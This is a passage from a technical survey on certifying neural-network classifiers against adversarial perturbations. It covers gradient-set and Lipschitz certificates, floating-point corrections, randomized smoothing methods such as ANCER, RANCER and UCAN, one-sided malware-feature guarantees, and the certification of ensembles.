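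Even an exactly computed bound can fail, because it applies to the network in exact arithmetic, while the computer rounds its calculations. For example, suppose a network with one input adds 2,048 in its first layer, subtracts 2,048 in its second and then subtracts 1.5, with a ReLU after each of the first two steps. For non-negative inputs, the exact score difference is h(x) = x − 1.5, which has slope 1. At x = 1 it equals −0.5, so the exact margin of 0.5 certifies every increase in x below 0.5.

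In half precision, the first layer computes 2,049 at x = 1 and rounds it to 2,048, so the computed score difference is −1.5. The next input that half precision can represent is about 1.001. There the sum is slightly more than 2,049 and rounds up to 2,050, making the computed score difference 0.5. A perturbation of about 0.001 changes the prediction, although the proof covers increases up to 0.5. The proof is correct for the exact function, but the computed function has jumps of 2. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* reports counterexamples in which a guarantee from real arithmetic fails in this way, and corrects the certificate for rounding error.

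The correction consists of subtracting the possible rounding error from the margin. Suppose that the computed value of h differs from the exact one by at most η at every input in P, and let r be the computed margin. Rounding can make the margin at x look too large by η, and it can raise the computed score difference at x + δ by another η. The prediction is therefore safe if

ρ(δ) + 2η < r.

This works for any enclosure, provided that the program computes ρ and η with outward rounding and no number in the network overflows. In the half-precision example, η is 1 and the computed margin is 1.5, so the corrected test certifies nothing. In single precision, numbers near 2,048 are about 0.00024 apart and η is half that. The computed margin is then 0.5, and the corrected certificate covers increases up to about 0.4998.

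## When a set certifies more than a constant

Enclosing a gradient set takes more work than computing a constant, and the benefit depends on which perturbations an attacker can make. A tight set certifies at least as much as a constant of the same kind, but often no more when we want to know how large a ball around the input is safe.

### The inclusion theorem

Petrov and colleagues state in Proposition 10 that the set certificate contains the constant certificate for every norm if both certificates treat the classes in the same way (uniform, class-wise or class-difference) and S is the smallest set for which the scores are S-Lipschitz.

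The proof rests on the inclusion noted earlier: S lies inside the dual-norm ball of radius L, where L is the largest dual norm of any gradient in S. Therefore

ρ_S(δ) ≤ L‖δ‖ for every δ.

Whenever L‖δ‖ is below the margin, ρ_S(δ) is too, so the set certificate also covers δ. Applying the inequality to each score separately proves the class-wise and uniform modes. Petrov and colleagues write out the proof for these two modes and include the class-difference mode in a diagram of all six certificates.

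They also argue that the set certificate is strictly larger for every norm if S is not symmetric about the origin, because any dual-norm ball that contains S also contains −S and so cannot equal S. This argument works if the convex hull of S is asymmetric, but asymmetry of S alone is not enough, because the certificate depends only on the hull. For example, the set of slopes {−1, 0.5, 1} is asymmetric, since it lacks −0.5, but its hull is [−1, 1], so it certifies exactly what the constant 1 certifies.

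### What a better norm can recover

Any bounded, closed, convex set K that is symmetric about the origin and has the origin in its interior defines a norm, called its gauge, so we can use norms other than l1, l2 and l-infinity. The gauge of a vector is the smallest factor by which we must scale K to contain it. If K is an ellipsoid, for example, the constant certificate is an ellipsoid too, and it can extend farther in directions where the gradients are small.

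*A Lipschitz Matrix for Parameter Reduction in Computational Science* (2019) fits such an ellipsoid to gradients. It looks for a matrix M with

(g·v)² ≤ ‖Mv‖₂² for every gradient g and every vector v,

and uses a semidefinite program to find the one whose squared entries have the smallest sum. The function then changes by at most ‖Mδ‖₂ under a perturbation δ, so ‖Mδ‖₂ < r is a certificate. The program works from a finite list of gradients, however, so the bound is a proof only if the ellipsoid also contains the gradients missing from the list.

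Let Q be the region that S certifies against one rival. A norm ball inside Q is symmetric, so it also lies inside −Q. A norm can therefore certify at most Q ∩ −Q, the perturbations δ for which S certifies both δ and −δ. If the gradients span the input space, the norm whose dual unit ball is the convex hull of S ∪ −S attains this limit.

The table shows the distance each choice certifies at a margin of 1 for the two-unit network above, whose gradients are (0, 0), (2, 0), (0, 1) and (2, 1).

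| Certificate | Area of the region | Largest l2 ball inside it |
|---|---|---|
| l2 ball | 0.63 | 0.447 |
| Largest ellipse with axes along the coordinates | 0.79 | 0.354 |
| Largest ellipse of any orientation | 1.36 | 0.417 |
| Best norm (a hexagon) | 1.50 | 0.447 |
| Gradient set | unlimited | 0.447 |

The ellipses cover more area than the l2 ball, but the largest l2 ball that fits inside each one is smaller. Eiras and colleagues, who obtain ellipsoids by adding noise to the input, therefore report volume separately from radius. The largest l2 ball in an ellipsoid has a radius equal to the shortest semi-axis. They measure volume with a "proxy radius", the geometric mean of the semi-axes, which is 0.5 for the ellipse with axes along the coordinates. Volume is less useful for comparing gradient sets, whose certified regions are often unbounded.

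### Why the radius stays the same

In class-difference mode, the largest ball inside the set certificate always has the same radius as the constant certificate. This follows from the definitions and explains the last column of the table.

To see why, consider the ball of perturbations with norm at most R. The set certifies this ball if s·δ stays below r for every gradient s in S and every δ in the ball. For a fixed s, the largest value of s·δ over the ball is R times the dual norm of s. The largest value over all gradients is therefore R·L, where L is the largest dual norm in S. The ball passes if R·L is below r, so the limiting radius is

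R = r / L,

which is the constant's formula. With several rivals, both methods give the smallest value of r_j / L_j.

Replacing exact class-difference constants with exact gradient sets therefore cannot raise certified accuracy at a fixed radius, the figure most certification papers report. Jordan and Dimakis's result on Clarke gradients extends this to ReLU networks. *LipBaB* (2021) computes exact local constants of ReLU networks for any l_p norm. When applied to a score difference, it already gives the largest radius that the gradient set of the same neighbourhood can certify.

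A gradient set can also certify less than the true distance to the decision boundary, falling short by the same amount as the constant. Brau and colleagues explain this shortfall for two classes and a 1-Lipschitz score difference. The distance to the boundary is a function of the input, and its gradient has length 1 almost everywhere. Wherever the score difference has a shorter gradient, it grows more slowly than the distance, so the margin underestimates that distance. A gradient set doesn't remove the shortfall because it has no information about where the shorter gradients occur. In a signed distance classifier, the score equals the distance to the boundary, so a constant of 1 certifies the full distance.

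### Uniform sets and the diameter condition

In uniform mode the radius can grow. The set certificate uses the differences s − s′ between members of S, and the largest dual norm of these differences is the diameter of S. By the argument above, the largest ball in the region has radius

r / diam(S), compared with r / (2L) for the constant.

By the triangle inequality, the diameter of S is at most 2L, so the radius certified by the set is never smaller than the radius certified by L. It is larger if the diameter is less than 2L. For a closed set and the l2 norm, the diameter is less than 2L unless S contains two gradients of length L that point in opposite directions.

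In the three-class example, the gradients of A and C are (3, 4) and (−3, −4), so the diameter is 10, which equals 2L, and the radius stays at 0.2. In the three-sector example, the gradients have length 1 but lie 120 degrees apart, so their diameter is 1.732 instead of 2. This raises the l2 radius from 0.866 to 1.

If some score has a zero gradient anywhere, the diameter is at least L, so the set can at most double the certified radius. Without a zero gradient, the gain has no upper limit. For example, if two linear scores of a single input variable have slopes 100 and 101, the constant certificate divides the margin by 202, while the set certificate divides it by the diameter, which is 1.

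The diameter is a single number, so a certificate that stores only the diameter can certify the same ball. A class-difference constant certifies a ball at least as large, because it never exceeds the diameter. If only the radius matters, bounding the score difference directly makes the uniform set unnecessary.

### Testing the perturbations an attacker can make

A set is more useful when the attacker's options don't form a ball. Let D be the set of perturbations available to the attacker. For each rival, the certificate covers all of D if

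the largest value of s·δ, over all s in S and all δ in D, is at most r,

or strictly less than r if a tie could change the prediction. We can evaluate this in either order. Taking the maximum over S first gives the support function of S at each perturbation. Taking the maximum over D first gives the support function of D at each gradient, which is the most that the attacker could gain if the network were linear with that gradient. The second order is convenient when S is a short list and D has a simple shape. If D is a ball of radius ε, it gives ε times the dual norm.

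For a fixed D, the test reduces S to one number, so a constant computed for D would work equally well. Keeping S is useful because the same set works for every D, including one that changes from input to input.

#### One-sided changes

Suppose the attacker can increase any input by any amount but cannot decrease it. If s has no positive entry, then s·δ is at most zero for every allowed δ. Otherwise, s·δ has no upper limit. The test passes if no gradient of f_j − f_c has a positive entry, however small the margin is.

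Malware detection fits this case. Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025), in *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*, point out that an attacker can make large changes to a program, because nobody looks at its binary code, as long as the program still works. Adding useless sections is easy, but removing imported functions may require the source code. They select 40 features that are difficult to reduce automatically, such as the number of sections and the number of imported functions. If the attacker can only increase these features, and the malware score never decreases when a feature increases, then no allowed change of any size makes detected malware look harmless, a guarantee that a norm ball cannot express. *Learning Security Classifiers with Verified Global Robustness Properties* (2021) applies the same principle to content that an attacker injects.

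The choice of features is essential. Gimenez and colleagues note that a histogram of byte frequencies would not work, because adding text made of other bytes lowers the proportion of a given byte.

The test also applies to changes that raise one feature and lower another. For example, replacing a call to CreateFile with a call to CreateFileEx lowers the count of CreateFile calls by 1 and raises the count of CreateFileEx calls by 1. If each available transformation adds a fixed vector v to the features, and the attacker can repeat transformations without limit, the test requires s·v ≤ 0 for every gradient s of the score difference and every such v.

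Gimenez and colleagues' ERDALT architecture has this property by design if the list is finite and known during training. It passes the features through a matrix G for which Gv has no negative entries, and then through a network whose output never decreases when its inputs increase. The gradient of the malware score is therefore Gᵀm for some vector m with no negative entries. Its inner product with v is m·(Gv), which cannot be negative, so no listed transformation lowers the score. In practice the network learns from examples of attacks, and the guarantee does not extend to transformations outside the list. Gimenez and colleagues therefore call ERDALT empirically robust, not certified.

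#### Pixel-range limits

A pixel that is already black cannot become darker. If pixel i can fall by at most l_i and rise by at most u_i, its largest contribution to s·δ is

max(u_i s_i, −l_i s_i),

and the test adds these contributions over all pixels. Suppose an image has two pixels with values 0 and 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, the score difference has the single gradient (−3, 1), and the margin is 0.2. If each pixel may change by up to 0.1, the l-infinity bound on the rise is 0.1 × 4 = 0.4, which exceeds the margin. But the first pixel can only rise, and that lowers the score difference. The actual limit is 0.1, so the test passes. Here D depends on the image, while the gradient set stays the same.

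#### Sparse changes

An attacker may be limited to changing t pixels, each by any amount within its range. The largest value of s·δ is then the sum of the t largest amounts that individual pixels can add. *Tight Robustness Certification Through the Convex Hull of ℓ0 Attacks* (Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen, 2025) uses this rule to bound linear functions inside a neural network verifier. In the paper's example, three inputs have values −0.3, 0 and 0.65, each can range from −1 to 1, and the attacker may change two of them. For a linear function with weights (2, −3, 7), the inputs can add at most 2.6, 3 and 2.45 respectively, so changing two can raise the function by at most 5.6. Changing all three could raise it by 8.05.

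The perturbations that change at most t inputs do not form a convex set. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen show that the convex hull of these perturbations is the intersection of the box of allowed values and a stretched l1 ball. As the number of inputs grows, the volume of the stretched ball approaches that of the hull, but the ball alone gives a much looser bound of t times the largest contribution. With weights (−2, 3, −7), the contributions are 1.4, 3 and 11.55. For two changes, the exact bound is 14.55, while the box alone gives 15.95 and the stretched ball alone gives 23.1.

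#### Why the test also covers the convex hull

The certified region for each rival is a polar set, which is convex. If a set S covers all inputs and certifies D, it therefore also certifies the convex hull of D. If the hull contains an unsafe perturbation, S cannot certify all of D. For example, the score difference h(x) = 4 min(x₁, x₂) − 1 equals −1 at the origin. It stays at −1 when either input alone rises by 1, but reaches 1 when both rise by 0.5, which changes the prediction. Since (0.5, 0.5) lies halfway between (1, 0) and (0, 1), S cannot certify both of those perturbations, even though both are safe.

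To avoid this, we can divide D into convex parts and compute a local gradient set for each. For sparse changes, each part corresponds to one choice of t pixels, and a 784-pixel MNIST image has about 80 million choices even when t = 3. CoVerD, the verifier that Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen extend, groups these choices into larger sets of pixels and splits a set only if its proof fails. Their bound lets CoVerD verify larger sets at once, which made it 3.2 times as fast (geometric mean) on its most difficult benchmarks.

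Without this division, the bounds can be too loose to be useful. When any single pixel could change, bound propagation alone verified 94 of 97 robust images for one MNIST network, but none of 94 for a large convolutional MNIST network and none of 61 for a CIFAR-10 network. This method bounds the network's outputs instead of enclosing its gradients, so these results are only indirect evidence about set certificates.

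### Tight for the worst classifier

Petrov and colleagues show in Proposition 9 that the uniform set certificate is the largest possible given only S and the margin. For any perturbation δ outside the certified region, some classifier with S-Lipschitz scores and the same margin changes its prediction at x + δ.

The proof constructs this classifier. Since δ lies outside the region, S contains two gradients a and b with (a − b)·δ > r. Let the two scores at an input y be

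f_c(y) = b·(y − x) + r and f_j(y) = a·(y − x).

At x the scores are r and 0, so the classifier predicts c with margin r. At x + δ the margin is r − (a − b)·δ, which is negative, so the prediction changes to j. Both scores are linear, and their gradients belong to S. In class-difference mode, one gradient s with s·δ > r is enough to change the prediction, because the score difference −r + s·(y − x) is positive at y = x + δ.

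The certificate is tight for the worst classifier consistent with S, but that classifier may differ greatly from the network we want to certify. The linear classifier in the proof has its most harmful gradients everywhere, while the real network may have them only far from x or along a short part of the path. For example, the perturbation (1.4, 0) is safe for the two-unit network, but the network's gradient set cannot certify it.

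The constant certificate is tight in the same sense, for the larger class of functions whose gradients have dual norm at most L. The set certifies more because it rules out some of these functions. Neither result measures how close a certificate comes to a trained network's true safe region.

### When a constant beats an enclosure

The inclusion theorem applies to the smallest gradient set, but in practice we have an enclosure E that may be much larger. The theorem then guarantees only that E certifies at least as much as the constant given by the largest dual norm in E. A separate method may find a smaller constant.

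This happens in the two-layer example of the previous section, where interval arithmetic gave bounds of −1 and 3 on both gradient entries. The largest l1 norm in this box is 6, so with a margin of 1 the largest l-infinity ball the box certifies has radius 0.167. The largest l1 norm of a true gradient is 4, which certifies a radius of 0.25. The box still certifies a radius larger than 0.25 in some directions, such as (−1, −1).

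LipSDP's smaller constants for the trained MNIST networks above suggest a similar reversal, although part of the difference may come from ZLip's last step, which only bounds the largest norm in its zonotope. Methods for computing constants are also improving. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (2025), for example, computes local constants and uses them in the usual margin formula to certify l2 balls around MNIST images.

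An enclosure can be combined with a Lipschitz constant. A constant L also gives an enclosure, the dual-norm ball of radius L. If convex sets E₁ and E₂ each contain every gradient of the score difference, so does E₁ ∩ E₂. A smaller set has a larger polar set, so the certificate from E₁ ∩ E₂ contains the regions certified by E₁ and E₂. Since this certificate is convex, it also contains the convex hull of the two regions. Taking the smaller of the two support functions at each δ would certify only the union of the regions.

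We can prove a perturbation in the hull safe without computing the intersection. Split it into two steps, δ = δ₁ + δ₂. Moving from x to x + δ₁ raises the score difference by at most ρ_{E₁}(δ₁), and moving on to x + δ raises it by at most ρ_{E₂}(δ₂). The prediction is safe if

ρ_{E₁}(δ₁) + ρ_{E₂}(δ₂) < r

for at least one split.

In the two-layer example, let E₁ be the l1 ball of radius 4 and E₂ the box from interval arithmetic. Neither set alone certifies the perturbation (0.28, 0.14), because E₁ allows a rise of 4 × 0.28 = 1.12 and E₂ allows 3 × 0.28 + 3 × 0.14 = 1.26, while the margin is 1. But the perturbation can be split into (0.14, 0.14) and (0.14, 0). E₁ limits the rise in the first step to 0.56, and E₂ limits the rise in the second to 0.42. The total rise is at most 0.98, so the perturbation is safe.

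The combined region can extend beyond the convex hull if one enclosure excludes the zero gradient. That enclosure's support function is then negative in some directions, so a guaranteed fall in one step can offset a larger rise in the other. The enclosures may also come from different class modes, since every gradient of f_j − f_c lies in the class-wise set S_j ⊕ (−S_c). We can therefore combine a class-wise set with a class-difference constant. Neither always certifies more than the other. With several rivals, we first combine the enclosures for each rival and then intersect the resulting regions.

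Local enclosures need more care when they cover different neighbourhoods. In the two-layer example, both enclosures cover the same convex neighbourhood, and both steps stay inside it. If E₁ instead covers a neighbourhood P₁ and E₂ covers P₂, only gradients at inputs in P₁ ∩ P₂ are guaranteed to lie in both enclosures. The combined certificate then holds only for perturbations that keep the input in P₁ ∩ P₂, so it may miss perturbations that one enclosure certifies alone.

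## Sets of admissible gradients for randomly smoothed classifiers

The enclosures described so far are all computed from a network's weights, and they loosen as the network gets deeper. Randomized smoothing replaces a classifier with the average of its outputs over random noise, and the noise distribution alone determines a set that contains every gradient of the averaged scores.

### What Gaussian noise guarantees

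Let f(x) be the score that a base classifier gives to one class, a number between 0 and 1. In most implementations f is 1 if the base classifier picks the class and 0 if it doesn't. The smoothed score is

g(x) = E[f(x + ε)],

where E denotes the average over the noise ε, whose coordinates are independent Gaussian variables with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The smoothed classifier predicts the class with the highest g.

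The base score may jump from 0 to 1, but g has a gradient everywhere, because moving x only moves the centre of the noise. Differentiating the noise density instead of f gives

∇g(x) = E[ε f(x + ε)] / σ².

To bound the length of this vector, take any direction u of length 1. The component of ε along u is a Gaussian variable with standard deviation σ, and its absolute value averages σ√(2/π). Since f never exceeds 1 in absolute value, the component of ∇g along u is at most

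√(2/π)/σ ≈ 0.80/σ.

Eiras and colleagues prove that every gradient of every smoothed score therefore lies in the l2 ball of this radius. The proof uses only the range of f, so the base classifier can be an ensemble or a network far too large for the methods of the previous sections.

In the terms of Petrov and colleagues, the smoothed scores are S-Lipschitz with this ball as S, and the set certificate is the same as the constant certificate. If the smoothed scores are 0.9 for the top class and 0.1 for the runner-up, the margin is 0.8, and the uniform certificate has radius 0.8/(2 × 0.80/σ), or about 0.50σ.

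Half of the looseness in this figure comes from allowing f to be −1, although f is never negative. When f is between 0 and 1, the component along u is largest if f is 1 wherever u·ε is positive and 0 elsewhere. This maximum is 0.40/σ, which doubles the radius to 1.00σ. The class-difference certificate also gives a radius of 1.00σ, but it uses the original constant because the difference between two scores can range from −1 to 1.

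### A bound that depends on the score

A class with a smoothed score of 0.9 cannot have a gradient of length 0.40/σ. The base score that attains this length equals 1 for exactly half of the noise, so its average is 0.5. If the average has to be p, the steepest choice sets f to 1 on the fraction p of the noise with the largest values of u·ε. This gives

‖∇g(x)‖₂ ≤ φ(Φ⁻¹(p)) / σ, with p = g(x).

Here φ is the standard Gaussian density, and Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard Gaussian variable is below with probability p. The bound is 0.40/σ at a score of 0.5, 0.18/σ at 0.9 or 0.1, and 0.03/σ at 0.99.

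In the earlier sections, restricting the inputs to a neighbourhood excluded steep gradients. Here the score excludes them unless it is close to 0.5. To use this along a whole path, we rescale the score to h(x) = Φ⁻¹(g(x)). By the chain rule, the gradient of h is the gradient of g divided by φ(Φ⁻¹(g)), so its length is at most 1/σ at every input. Since Φ⁻¹ is increasing, the rescaling doesn't change which class has the highest score.

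In the example the rescaled scores are 1.28 and −1.28. Their margin is 2.56, and dividing it by 2/σ gives a radius of 1.28σ. For general scores p_A and p_B of the top two classes, the radius is

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

This is the standard formula of randomized smoothing. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019 that no larger radius can be certified if only p_A is known and the rival class may have all the remaining probability. The worst case is a linear base classifier, which predicts the top class on one side of a hyperplane and the rival class on the other.

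### Sampling the scores

Computing the average over the noise exactly is intractable for a deep network, so a program runs the base classifier on many noisy copies of x, counts the votes, and computes a lower confidence bound on p_A and an upper one on p_B. The guarantee is therefore probabilistic, and if a bound is wrong, the certified radius may be too large. A common setting uses 100 samples to choose the class and 100,000 to bound its score, with a failure probability of 0.001 for each input.

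Sampling also limits the radius. Even if all 100,000 copies receive the same class, the lower bound on p_A is only 0.99993, which certifies 3.8σ. Certifying a larger ball requires more samples or stronger noise, and stronger noise makes images harder to classify. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) lists the number of samples as one of the method's two main limitations. The other is that the base network usually needs training on noisy inputs before it produces useful certificates.

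### Adding the measured gradient

The standard radius assumes that the gradient at x has the largest norm the score allows. In *Tight Second-Order Certificates for Randomized Smoothing*, Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020) derive a larger radius for cases where the gradient's norm is known to be smaller.

The worst base classifier then picks the class only in a slab between two parallel hyperplanes, with x inside. Let a < 0 < b be the positions of the hyperplanes relative to x, in units of σ. The score and the gradient length fix them through

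Φ(b) − Φ(a) = p and φ(b) − φ(a) = σ‖∇g(x)‖₂,

and after a perturbation δ the score is still at least

Φ(b − ‖δ‖₂/σ) − Φ(a − ‖δ‖₂/σ).

The certified radius is the length at which this falls to 0.5. At the maximum gradient length, the hyperplane at a moves to infinity and the formula gives the standard radius. At zero gradient, the two hyperplanes are equally far from x, and the certified radius is 1.64σ instead of the standard 1.28σ for a score of 0.9, and 0.68σ instead of 0.25σ for a score of 0.6.

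Levine and colleagues call the gains relatively small. Because they also prove the bound is tight, they describe this as a fundamental negative result. The gradient at x is zero if the rival class occupies two opposite sides of x, each with half of the remaining probability, so the rival doesn't have to surround x evenly.

The formula uses only the gradient's length because knowing its direction cannot increase the certified radius, though it could enlarge a certified region of another shape. If the gradient has the maximum length, the base classifier must be linear, so the direction determines the smoothed classifier. The true safe region is then a half-space, but the standard certificate covers only a ball inside it.

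In practice, the gradient length must also be estimated from samples, and a sound certificate needs an upper confidence bound on it. The estimator of Levine and colleagues draws pairs of independent noise vectors and averages their inner product times the two base scores. The number of samples it needs grows in proportion to the number of input coordinates, so they test it with 100 million samples on small problems, such as points in the plane and digits reduced to 7 × 7 pixels. A variant called Gaussian dipole smoothing removes the explicit dependence on dimension, but they call its improvements on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet marginal.

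### Noise that depends on direction

Equal noise in every coordinate always produces a ball. To obtain other shapes, give coordinate i its own standard deviation σ_i. Dividing each coordinate by its σ_i turns the noise back into standard Gaussian noise and the base classifier into a different base classifier, to which the bound on h still applies. In the original coordinates, every gradient s of h satisfies

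√(σ₁²s₁² + … + σ_d²s_d²) ≤ 1.

This gradient set is an ellipsoid, narrow in the coordinates with strong noise. Its polar set gives the certified region

√((δ₁/σ₁)² + … + (δ_d/σ_d)²) < ½(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)),

which is long in those same coordinates. With scores of 0.9 and 0.1 and noise levels of 0.25 and 1 on two pixels, the region extends 0.32 along the first pixel and 1.28 along the second.

Eiras and colleagues prove this certificate by bounding the gradient directly and use it in a method called ANCER. They also treat uniform noise, drawn from −λ_i to λ_i in coordinate i. Moving x along that coordinate changes the average only at the two ends of the interval, so the partial derivative of g is at most 1/(2λ_i) in absolute value. The gradient set is now a box, and the certified region is a stretched l1 ball, or generalized cross-polytope:

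|δ₁|/λ₁ + … + |δ_d|/λ_d < p_A − p_B.

All these regions extend equally far in opposite directions, whatever noise is used. If f is an allowed base score, so is 1 − f, and its gradients are the negatives of those of f. A set that holds for every base classifier must therefore be symmetric, so it cannot be used to tell which sign of a perturbation is harmless.

### Measuring certified volume

ANCER compares volumes using the proxy radius, the geometric mean of the semi-axes. In the two-pixel example, this radius is 0.64, twice the radius of the largest l2 ball inside the region.

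In high dimensions, a small increase in proxy radius greatly increases volume. For CIFAR-10 images, which have 3,072 coordinates, a proxy radius 1% larger means a volume about 10¹³ times as large. *Projected Randomized Smoothing for Certified Adversarial Robustness* (Pfrommer et al., 2023) reports certified volumes many orders of magnitude above those of earlier methods on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, but such gains can correspond to small increases in proxy radius. Its classifier first projects the image into a space with fewer dimensions and adds noise only there. If the projection is linear, a perturbation that it removes cannot affect the prediction, so the certified region extends very far in those directions. The paper also finds that classifiers without the projection are vulnerable to such perturbations, which suggests that at least some of the added volume matters to an attacker. Volume alone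 cannot establish this, because it counts all directions equally.

### Choosing an ellipsoid for each input

One ellipsoid is unlikely to suit every image, so ANCER searches for the noise levels that certify the largest volume around each x. Let θ₁, …, θ_d be the noise levels (σ_i or λ_i) and r(x, θ) the right-hand side of the certificate. ANCER maximises

r(x, θ) · (θ₁ θ₂ ⋯ θ_d)^(1/d),

subject to the condition that the shortest semi-axis, min θ_i · r(x, θ), is at least the best radius found with equal noise. It starts from that equal noise and takes 100 gradient steps, estimating r from 100 noisy copies each time. In practice it replaces the condition with a reward for a longer shortest axis and doesn't let any θ_i fall below its starting value. These estimates need not be sound, since the standard certification procedure draws new samples afterwards.

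The base networks in the table, a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 for ImageNet, were trained with Gaussian noise. The first method uses the training noise, and the second optimises a single σ for each input. Eiras and colleagues trained several networks with different noise levels and reported the best network at each radius.

| | Fixed σ | One σ per input | ANCER |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, certified at l2 radius 0.5 | 51% | 62% | 77% |
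| CIFAR-10, certified at l2 radius 1 | 27% | 39% | 53% |
| CIFAR-10, average radius | 0.72 | 1.12 | 1.45 |
| CIFAR-10, average proxy radius | 0.72 | 1.12 | 1.77 |
| ImageNet, certified at l2 radius 1 | 41% | 46% | 62% |
| ImageNet, average radius | 1.10 | 1.23 | 1.81 |
| ImageNet, average proxy radius | 1.10 | 1.23 | 1.98 |

ANCER's gains depend on how the base network was trained. With MACER, a training method that maximises the certified radius, ANCER certifies 34% of CIFAR-10 images at radius 1, against 40% for a single σ per input. For l1 perturbations, ANCER mostly improves the certified volume. On ImageNet, it raises certified accuracy at l1 radius 1 from 46% to 48% and the average proxy radius from 0.73 to 1.51. Certifying an ImageNet image takes 147 seconds with ANCER, compared with 110 for fixed noise.

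ANCER's ellipsoids have their axes along the pixel coordinates. Rumezhak, Eiras and colleagues (2023), in *RANCER*, allow rotated ones by using Gaussian noise with a full covariance matrix A, which certifies every δ with

√(δᵀA⁻¹δ) < ½(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

The paper prints the formula with the diagonal matrix of variances in place of A, which is correct only in the rotated coordinates. Optimising all of A would take too much computation, so RANCER optimises only the noise level along each axis. It takes the directions of the axes from the eigenvectors of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss at x.

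On CIFAR-10 with a pre-trained ResNet-18, Rumezhak and colleagues report that rotation raises certified accuracy from 75% to 81% at radius 0.25 and from 43% to 48% at radius 0.5. This is evidence that rotation helps on that network, but it isn't a new record, since both figures at radius 0.5 are well below the 77% in the table above. RANCER takes 19.1 seconds per image, compared with 7.65 for ANCER on the same hardware. It must also store a matrix of 9.4 million numbers per image, while ANCER stores 3,072.

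### The noise must not change with the perturbation

Each of these certificates applies to a smoothed classifier with fixed noise. But a system that optimises the noise for every input would choose different noise at x + δ than at x, so a different function would make the prediction there. The gradient shows what is missing from the proof. If the noise level is a differentiable function σ(x), the gradient of g(x, σ(x)) has the extra term

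(∂g/∂σ) ∇σ(x),

which the noise distribution doesn't bound. An attacker could target the step that chooses the noise.

ANCER and RANCER fix this with a memory that stores each certified input with its region and prediction, following a method by Alfarra and colleagues. A later input that falls inside a stored region receives the stored prediction. If a new region overlaps a stored one with a different prediction, the system shrinks the new region until the two no longer overlap. ANCER's published figures are calculated more conservatively, with any overlap between two regions counted as an abstention.

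Checking the memory takes longer as the number of stored inputs grows, and Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025) object in *Dual Randomized Smoothing* that such methods cannot process inputs in parallel. Predictions also depend on the order in which inputs arrive. Eiras and colleagues found few overlaps among clean test images and judged this effect almost negligible. But if an attacker submits x + δ before the system has seen x, no stored region protects x + δ, and the certificate that x would have received does not affect the prediction.

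Letting σ(x) vary smoothly and proving a bound for the combined function has not worked well either. *Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing* (2021) shows that in high dimensions σ(x) must change very slowly, and criticises earlier work for claiming invalid results. The difficulty comes from the length of the Gaussian noise vector, which with 3,072 coordinates is about 55σ and varies by only about 0.7σ. Raising σ by 5% adds 2.8σ to the typical length, so the old and new noise distributions barely overlap, and a base classifier could give entirely different outputs under each.

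Sun and colleagues avoid both the memory and this restriction. A second smoothed classifier chooses σ from a short list, and the usual radius formula certifies that its choice is the same throughout a ball around x. Inside that ball ∇σ is zero, so the extra term vanishes. The final radius is the smaller of the two certified radii, and the two failure probabilities add. The method takes about 60% more computation than standard smoothing. It improves certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 over earlier input-dependent methods by 15.6% at radius 0.5 and 20.0% at radius 0.75.

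Their noise is the same in every coordinate. The argument would also cover a list of ellipsoids, but the certified region would then be the intersection of the chosen ellipsoid with the ball on which the choice is constant. This ball would cut off the ellipsoid's long axes, which give it its advantage.

### Direction-dependent noise without a memory

*Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* reports much larger numbers for its method, UCAN. UCAN gets its certificate from the change of variables described above, which works for any norm and noise distribution that already has a certificate for equal noise. The paper claims tighter bounds than ANCER, but the two formulas are identical for Gaussian noise, and the methods differ in how they choose that noise.

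In UCAN's strongest version, one small network takes x as input and produces an offset for every pixel, and another produces the noise levels. This version certifies 65% of CIFAR-10 images at radius 2.25, while the best earlier method it was compared with certifies 23%. On ImageNet, it certifies 38% at radius 3.5, against 19%.

These figures do not describe a classifier that anyone could run under attack. The paper treats the guarantee as sound because the noise depends only on the clean input x and stays fixed for every perturbation δ. But a deployed system receives only x + δ, so it cannot reproduce that noise. The offset makes the problem worse because it doesn't appear in the certificate. For example, a generator could classify x with an undefended network and add a strong pattern representing the answer. With the offset held fixed, no small perturbation could hide the pattern, so the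 certified radius would be huge, yet an attacker could still change the prediction by fooling the undefended network.

UCAN's second version learns one map of offsets and noise levels for a whole dataset. This gives a single fixed function, so the certificate applies without a memory. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, it improves certified accuracy modestly when measured by radius but substantially when measured by proxy radius. Training reduces the noise on the pixels that matter most, usually those near the centre, and increases it elsewhere. The increase lengthens some axes of the ellipsoid, but the radius still depends on the pixel with the least noise. On ImageNet, where the position of the object varies, the generator does not seem to find any region that matters in every image.

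## Averaging several classifiers: what gradient sets show about ensembles

An ensemble averages the outputs of several networks on the same input, which often makes predictions more accurate. Researchers disagree about whether ensembles also enlarge certified regions. Two papers reported clear gains, but Petrov and colleagues later developed S-Lipschitzness to study this question and concluded that an ensemble rarely certifies more than its best member. Much of the disagreement comes from whether researchers average the networks before or after applying randomized smoothing, which averages a network's outputs over many noisy copies of an input.

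### The gradient set of an average

An ensemble of N classifiers scores each class by averaging the members' scores with non-negative weights α₁, …, α_N that sum to 1. Let c be the class the ensemble predicts, and fix one rival class. For member m, let h_m be the rival's score minus the score of c, let S_m be the gradient set of h_m, and let r_m = −h_m(x) be the margin, which is negative if the member scores the rival above c. Subscripts here refer to members, not classes.

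The gradient of an average is the average of the gradients, so every gradient of the ensemble's score difference lies in the weighted Minkowski sum

α₁S₁ ⊕ … ⊕ α_N S_N.

Support functions add in the same way, so the rival stays behind if

α₁ρ_{S₁}(δ) + … + α_N ρ_{S_N}(δ) < α₁r₁ + … + α_N r_N,

and the certified region contains the perturbations that pass this test against every rival. This is Theorem 3 of Petrov and colleagues.

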